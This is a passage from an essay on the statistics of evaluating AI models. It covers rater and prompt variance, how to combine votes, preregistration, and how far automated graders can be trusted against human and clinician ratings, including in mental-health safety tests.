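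The second and third intervals cover the randomness in the models' answers, but only as part of the variation between prompts. To measure it separately, researchers have to generate several answers to each prompt, and they mustn't count those answers as separate prompts. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) has 40 rated outputs in each condition, all from repeated runs of eight task templates, and acknowledges that its intervals treat them as independent. If each template supplied five outputs with a correlation of 0.5, the 40 outputs would give about as much information as 13 independent ones.

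One way to include prompts and raters is a *mixed-effects model*, which estimates how much each varies:

$$y = \mu + \beta m + (a_r + b_r m) + (c_p + d_p m) + e$$

Here $m$ is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, and $\beta$ is the new model's average lead. Rater $r$ has a general leniency $a_r$ and a preference for the new model $b_r$. The terms $c_p$ and $d_p$ are the corresponding effects for prompt $p$. Researchers who include $a_r$ but omit $b_r$ correct for differences in leniency but still get an interval that is too narrow. If there are several answers per prompt, the statistical model also needs a term for each answer.

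A *two-way bootstrap* needs fewer assumptions:

1. Draw a new set of prompts at random from those in the study, allowing repeats.
2. Draw a new set of raters in the same way, keeping each rater's judgments together.
3. Calculate the lead from the judgments that these raters made on these prompts.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results.

This works badly with very few raters. With three, one draw in nine consists of the same person three times.

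Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, point out that nearly all existing significance tests in AI evaluation capture only the variation between inputs. Their method redraws items and then ratings within each item, as if every rating came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of this assumption using 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all judged for safety. They simulated one model that labelled conversations as people do and another with 30% of its labels scrambled. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy (the probability of a difference at least this large between equally good models) was 0.019 when they ignored who had given each rating and 0.045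 when they redrew whole raters. With 20% of labels scrambled, the difference was significant at 25,000 ratings when they ignored who had given each rating, but was not significant even at 50,000 when they redrew whole raters.

### More items or more raters per item

Suppose researchers can afford $B$ judgments and collect $K$ per item. Leaving aside differences between raters, the variance of the average lead is

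$$\frac{K\sigma^2_{items} + \sigma^2_{error}}{B},$$

where $\sigma^2_{items}$ combines prompts and outputs. It is smallest when $K$ is 1. In the invented study, 500 prompts with one judgment each would give a variance 2.6 times smaller than 100 prompts with five. Ouyang and colleagues collected one label for most comparisons to save money, but for estimating a win rate this was also the efficient choice.

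Experiments with professional translators also support collecting one rating per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) repeatedly drew small studies from nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments and checked whether one study's significant differences kept their direction in another. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The researchers caution that the better design depends on whether raters or documents add more noise. For a simple average, though, the formula implies that one rating per item is never worse than several ratings of fewer items if new items are free, and that the noise affects only the size of the gain.

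Items aren't always free. If preparing one costs $c$ times as much as a judgment, the best number of judgments per item is about

$$K = \sqrt{c\,\frac{\sigma^2_{error}}{\sigma^2_{items}}}.$$

With the invented variances and a cost ratio of 4, the result is 2.5. Researchers also need at least two ratings on some items to measure agreement, and more to learn how raters divide on a particular answer.

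The last of these purposes explains why Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, recommend many more raters per item. They simulated human labels together with two models, one that matched the people's labels and one whose labels were partly noise. They based the simulations on real datasets, tried 100 to 50,000 ratings in total with 1 to 500 per item, and looked for the smallest total that reliably separated the models. These are the results for three of the datasets with 30% noise:

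| Dataset | Does the model match the majority's label? | Does it match the full spread of labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive content, 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

Pandita and colleagues conclude that about 1,000 ratings can be enough, usually with more than ten per item, but that the best split between items and raters depends on the measure. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, summarise the advice as using more items to test whether a model matches the majority and more raters to capture the range of opinion. They say the usual three to five raters per item are often too few.

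The advice fits tests of how well a model reproduces human opinion, but it doesn't carry over directly to win rates, where people judge the models' answers and there are no reference labels to match. The totals in the last column also correspond to only six to eight items. Sets this small work in the simulation because the worse model has the same proportion of noise on every item. A real model might give a dangerous answer to one prompt in 50, and a set of eight prompts would miss this 85% of the time. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other kinds of noise or check their results with newly collected data.

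### Averages, majorities and weighted votes

When several people judge an item, researchers can average their votes or take the majority, which discards the size of the minority. If 60% of people prefer the new model's answer on every prompt, averaging gives a win rate of 60% however many raters judge each prompt. Majority votes give about 65% with three raters per prompt, 68% with five and 85% with 25. Win rates based on majority votes are therefore comparable only between studies with the same number of raters per item.

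A third approach gives more weight to raters who seem more accurate. The classic version, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates the correct labels and the raters' accuracy together:

1. Start with a provisional label for each item, usually the majority's.
2. Treat these labels as correct and calculate how often each rater gives each answer when another is correct.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters with fewer errors.
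4. Repeat the second and third steps until the labels settle.

In the third step, the probability that item $i$ has the true label $t$ is

$$P(T_i = t \mid \text{votes}) = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}.$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the share of all items whose true label is $t$, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y}$ is the probability that rater $j$ answers $y$ when the true label is $t$.

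Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use this method to prepare human preferences for training a model. They also give contested comparisons less influence on the training, but always at least half the maximum. They say they are not forcing a single correct answer on people, but their formula counts a vote against the estimated truth as an error.

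That assumption helps when raters are careless, but it misleads when a minority has noticed something the others missed. Suppose five raters judge 50 answers from each of two models. All five call 25 of the old model's answers and 15 of the new model's answers harmful. Only raters D and E call another 20 of the new model's answers harmful, and everyone accepts the rest.

| Way of combining the votes | Old model's harm score | New model's harm score |
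|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 46% |
| Majority vote | 50% | 30% |
| Dawid-Skene | 50% | 30% |
| Average with a penalty for division (explained below) | 50% | 55% |
| If D and E are right | 50% | 70% |

Dawid-Skene starts from the majority's labels, so A, B and C look perfect, and D and E appear to wrongly flag a third of the harmless answers. The next estimate gives A, B and C even more weight, and the 20 answers are still labeled "harmless" with near certainty.

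Weighting can overrule a majority. Suppose only A, D and E judge another answer, and D and E call it harmful but A does not. The answer is harmful by simple vote, but its chance of being harmful under Dawid-Skene is about 6% if each rater has a 1% error rate apart from D's and E's supposed false alarms.

D and E might be pharmacists who know that two medicines are dangerous together, in which case they are right and the method has given their votes less weight because they know more. They might belong to a group that the 20 answers insult, so that their judgment reflects different values rather than an error. Or they might be clicking carelessly, in which case the weighting is correct. The votes are identical in all three cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, whichever formula is used.

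Zou and colleagues treat disagreement as a real difference between people. They score an answer by

$$V = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\text{average of } e^{-\beta R}\right),$$

where $R$ is each person's satisfaction and $\beta$ sets how heavily the score penalises divisive answers. They designed it for choosing among candidate answers, but it can also compare models. Let $R$ be 1 for "harmless" and 0 for "harmful", and let the harm score be $1 - V$. With $\beta$ at 2, each contested answer counts as 63% harmful instead of 40%, and the new model does worse than the old one. The penalty protects minorities, but it also lets careless raters make a good answer look divisive. And the votes don't determine $\beta$. Below about 0.8, the new model comes out ahead again.

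### Choosing the analysis after seeing the votes

As in Jha's study, a developer could combine these votes by whichever method favours the new model and report only that result. The developer can also choose how to handle ties, what to exclude and which criterion to use. If two models are equally good and a researcher runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance that at least one finds a significant difference is 40%, and the chance that at least one favours the new model is 22%. Analyses of the same votes are not independent, so the chances are lower in practice, but they still exceed the intended error rate. Stopping early also raises the error rate. A researcher who tests after every 100 comparisons, up to 1,000, and stops at the first significant result has about a 19% chance of a false positive.

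Preregistration limits this freedom. Card and colleagues recommend writing an analysis plan and calculating statistical power before collecting human ratings. Such planning seems rare in research on generated text. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a survey in which 23% of papers reported significance tests and 13% explicitly stated their hypotheses.

For a claim of better alignment, the plan should name one main criterion and the smallest difference that would matter. It should also specify where the prompts come from, how many items and raters the study will use, when collection stops, who is excluded, how ties count, how votes are combined and which test determines the result. Researchers can still explore other analyses if they label them exploratory or confirm the results on judgments they had set aside.

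A plan can't prevent every kind of selection. A developer could register several studies and publicise only the one that succeeded, unless the register is public and someone checks it. The developer could also choose majority voting in advance because it expects that rule to hide minority objections to its model. The plan should give a reason for each choice, and the developer should release the individual votes so that critics can combine them differently.

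## How errors in human ratings pass into automated graders

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use automated graders instead. The case for trusting a grader still usually rests on human ratings:

1. People label a sample of outputs.
2. The developer compares the grader's labels with theirs and accepts the grader if the two agree well enough.
3. The grader scores later models, often with no people involved.

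A mistake that raters make in the first step can therefore affect verdicts on models that don't exist yet.

OpenAI's mental-health tests have reached the third step. When it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI said the tests from October 2025 had become part of its standard pre-launch safety review. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, based on internal evaluations. Clinicians advised on that update, but the announcement includes no clinician ratings of the responses. OpenAI did not report in either of its October 2025 documents how closely its graders match clinicians' labels, so outsiders can't check the second step.

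### The ceiling on agreement

Raters' mistakes limit how well any grader can agree with them. Suppose each item has a correct yes-or-no answer, people find it 85% of the time, and all errors are independent. Two people then agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of items, because they can be right together or wrong together. A grader that is right on a share $g$ of the items agrees with a person on a share

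$$0.85g + 0.15(1-g).$$

If the grader is right 95% of the time, it agrees with a person on 81.5% of items. Even a perfect grader would agree with the person on only 85%.

Many researchers accept a grader that agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) says that such a result "supports using the judges to score the benchmark at scale". *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, applies the same standard to 90 responses. Its grader agreed with a person 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). If all errors were independent, each person would be right about 94% of the time and the grader about 92%.

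In the example with 85% accuracy, a grader that just met this standard would be wrong on 15% of items, as often as one person. Combining several people's ratings can reduce random mistakes, but running the same grader again may only repeat its mistakes.

Comparing a grader with a consensus can also make the grader look better than it is. In the example, a majority of three people is right 94% of the time. A grader no more accurate than one person would agree with that majority on 81% of items, while two people agree with each other on only 74.5%. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) gives this as the likely reason its grader agreed with people's average scores better than people agreed with one another.

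If a grader only has to agree with people as well as they agree with each other, the standard is easy to meet when people agree poorly. For *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), people and a grader labelled whether a chatbot had given in to a user's challenge. Kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between a person and the grader. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to ambiguous cases, which is plausible, but agreement this low would also be consistent with a poor grader.

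### Errors that people and graders share

The assumption of independent errors is generous. Developers often train language models on human ratings, and a confident tone may mislead both people and graders. Suppose that people still agree with each other on 74.5% of items and with the grader on 81.5%, but that on some items everyone, including the grader, makes the same mistake. The table shows how accurate they would then be:

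| Items on which everyone makes the same mistake | Each person is right | The grader is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 95% |
| 10% | 75% | 85% |
| 20% | 64% | 76% |

The agreement figures are identical in all three rows, so a developer can't tell from them which row applies. Choosing the grader that agrees most with people can also mean choosing a worse one. In the second row, a perfect grader would agree with a person on only 75% of items, while a grader that made the shared mistakes and no others would agree on 85%.

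Adding graders helps less than it seems to, because graders also share errors with each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders. By the design-effect formula, 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten are equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system was significantly better only if the researchers ignored the shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that graders agreed more with each other than with human labels. Errors that graders share with people are harder to measure, because researchers usually treat the human labels as the right answers.

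Shared errors can also favour particular models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had models mark other models' answers to questions with known solutions. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It underrated stronger models. A grader based on an older model could therefore understate how much newer models have improved.

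### OpenAI's automated scores and its clinicians

In OpenAI's October 2025 report, the automated results look far more impressive than the human ones. OpenAI compared the updated GPT-5 with the August version on more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic, and automated graders scored how often each version complied with OpenAI's guidelines. The third column below converts these scores into the kind of reduction that OpenAI reported from its clinicians' ratings.

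| Topic | Compliant responses according to graders, August → October | Reduction in non-compliant responses | Reduction in undesired responses according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% → 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% → 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | 42% |

These figures don't show that the graders exaggerated the improvement. The two comparisons use different older models and probably different sets of conversations, and clinicians would not necessarily call a response undesired because it breaks OpenAI's guidelines. If GPT-4o had failed 13% of the automated mental-health tests, the fall to 8% would also have been a reduction of about 39%. GPT-4o would then have done far better than the August GPT-5, a possibility that OpenAI's figures neither confirm nor rule out.

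Two features of the automated tests probably enlarged the gain. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models had handled badly, which partly explains the low starting scores. It also used the same guides to good and bad behaviour to teach the model and to track its performance, so the updated model may have learned OpenAI's standard better than it learned the clinicians'.

Gains were smaller on two existing OpenAI self-harm tests. Scores rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on one, a 47% reduction in failures, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on the other, a 44% reduction.

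OpenAI could compare the two methods directly by running its graders on the 1,800 responses that clinicians have already judged. It would need to report agreement separately for each model, because the graders would overstate the improvement if they were more lenient than clinicians towards only the new model.

### Graders for psychosis and counselling

Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested automated graders on replies to people with psychosis. They turned 16 case descriptions from the clinical literature into messages and collected replies from four chatbots. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 replies, agreeing at a kappa of 0.80, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The best of three graders agreed with the resulting labels at a kappa of 0.75, and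 the other two at 0.68 and 0.56. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than the best grader alone.

Agreement varied widely between the questions behind these averages. The majority vote had a kappa of 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished or encouraged the user's delusion. The second question is harder to define, and a mistake on it could be dangerous. Clinicians had helped to write the questions, but the two raters had no clinical training, so a grader could agree closely with the raters and still miss what a psychiatrist would notice.

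The verdict can depend on which questions a grader uses. Reese and colleagues mark a reply down if it challenges the user's delusion, gives advice other than a referral, or encourages the user to keep talking. OpenAI published an example of a safe response to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The response states that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", suggests breathing exercises and adds "Let's keep talking." It would fail on three of Reese and colleagues' seven questions. Two graders could each apply one of these standards perfectly and reach opposite verdicts, and their accuracy would not show which standard is better for patients.

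A larger study by Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, used 1,000 requests for support, each with nine replies from language models and one from a person. Three people with psychiatric training and four automated graders scored the replies on seven qualities, which produced 70,000 ratings from each grader. The researchers averaged each model's scores and calculated the ICC between graders and experts. These are the ranges across the four graders for three of the qualities:

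| Quality | ICC for consistency | Grader's average minus experts' (1–5 scale) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85–0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.92–1.51 |
| Empathy | 0.84–0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 1.12–1.39 |
| Safety | 0.26–0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.45–0.55 |

The graders' safety scores were the closest to the experts' (last column), although Badawi and colleagues conclude that graders can't yet judge safety reliably. The ICC for safety is probably low because the experts gave all nine models average safety scores between 4.46 and 4.96, leaving little difference to detect. But the study is weak evidence that graders judge safety well, since a grader that gave every reply a 5 would also have come close to the experts' averages. The high ICC for guidance shows that graders ranked the nine models much as the experts did, but it is little evidence of whether they could spot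 a single bad reply.

### Tests for replacing raters

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal rule for deciding whether an automated grader can replace human raters. Applying the rule requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Set one rater aside.
2. For each item, check whether the grader's label or this rater's label agrees better with the labels of the remaining raters.
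3. Let $\rho_g$ be the share of items on which the grader does at least as well as the rater, and $\rho_r$ the share on which the rater does at least as well as the grader. Test whether $\rho_g > \rho_r - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the grader's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The grader passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

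On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models passed. None passed on MT-Bench, where experts choose between chatbots' answers, as they would in a study of win rates. On a dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed for sensitivity, but none passed for four of the other nine qualities.

Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. With enough items, a grader that does at least as well as an expert on 70% of items could pass even if the expert does at least as well as the grader on 85%. The larger allowance may be a sensible way to save money, but it makes the test more lenient where expertise matters most. Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for labels such as yes or no, a grader gets a perfect score by always choosing the majority's label. A grader would therefore score lower if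 it caught a dangerous combination of medicines that most raters had missed.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the grader's, and tests whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than $0.1(1-\alpha)$. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings passed, rising to 95 when each model used its best prompt. On a set of images with known labels, the test passed eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

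Under the test by Omar and colleagues, a grader may lower alpha, the measure of agreement, by more when people agree less with each other. Alpha among people was only 0.20 on the DICES safety ratings, so a grader may lower it by up to 0.08. With their best prompts, four models passed on these ratings as a whole, but only one passed in every demographic group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a grader shares with people. A pass means that the grader can acceptably replace one more rater from the same pool. If that pool were the VERA-MH clinicians, who all worked for one company, the grader could reproduce the company's view of risk.

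### Using graders on later models

Automated graders have advantages over human raters. They can judge thousands of responses cheaply, and the same grader can score an old and a new model together, whereas raters hired a year later may be stricter than the first group. In the ReproNLP repeats, language models also helped to identify human studies with unusual results. Developers can also correct for some known biases. On HealthBench, a test of health advice on which longer answers can score higher, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) deducts 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

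Automated graders are not always more consistent than people. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models grade the same MT-Bench comparisons three times each. Alpha between a grader's own runs ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and the most consistent grader gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Removing the randomness makes verdicts repeatable, but when the graders judged whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, it made them slightly less accurate than a majority vote of three runs. Newer models may be more consistent, but a consistent grader can still repeat the same mistake.

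A grader's errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a grader correctly labels 95% of acceptable responses and 95% of unacceptable ones. If a new model halves the true rate of unacceptable responses from 2% to 1%, the share of responses the grader flags falls only from 6.8% to 5.9%, because most of its flags are false alarms.

Automated results can also conflict. In August 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on a self-harm test with simulated users, but saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments. It released the model and promised to investigate. OpenAI doesn't say whether clinicians read the failed responses, a review that could have shown whether the responses were bad or the grader had misjudged them. It also warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so a check of last year's grader may not apply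 to this year's.

Developers can correct an automated grader's score for each new model by having people label a random sample of the model's responses. Suppose the grader flags 8% of 5,000 responses. Clinicians label a random 300 of the 5,000 and flag 12%, while the grader flags 9% of the same 300. The corrected estimate is 8% + (12% − 9%), or 11%. This is closer to the share these clinicians would have flagged among all 5,000, but it still includes any mistakes they all make. To find those mistakes, developers need items whose correct labels come from another source, such as responses with planted errors.
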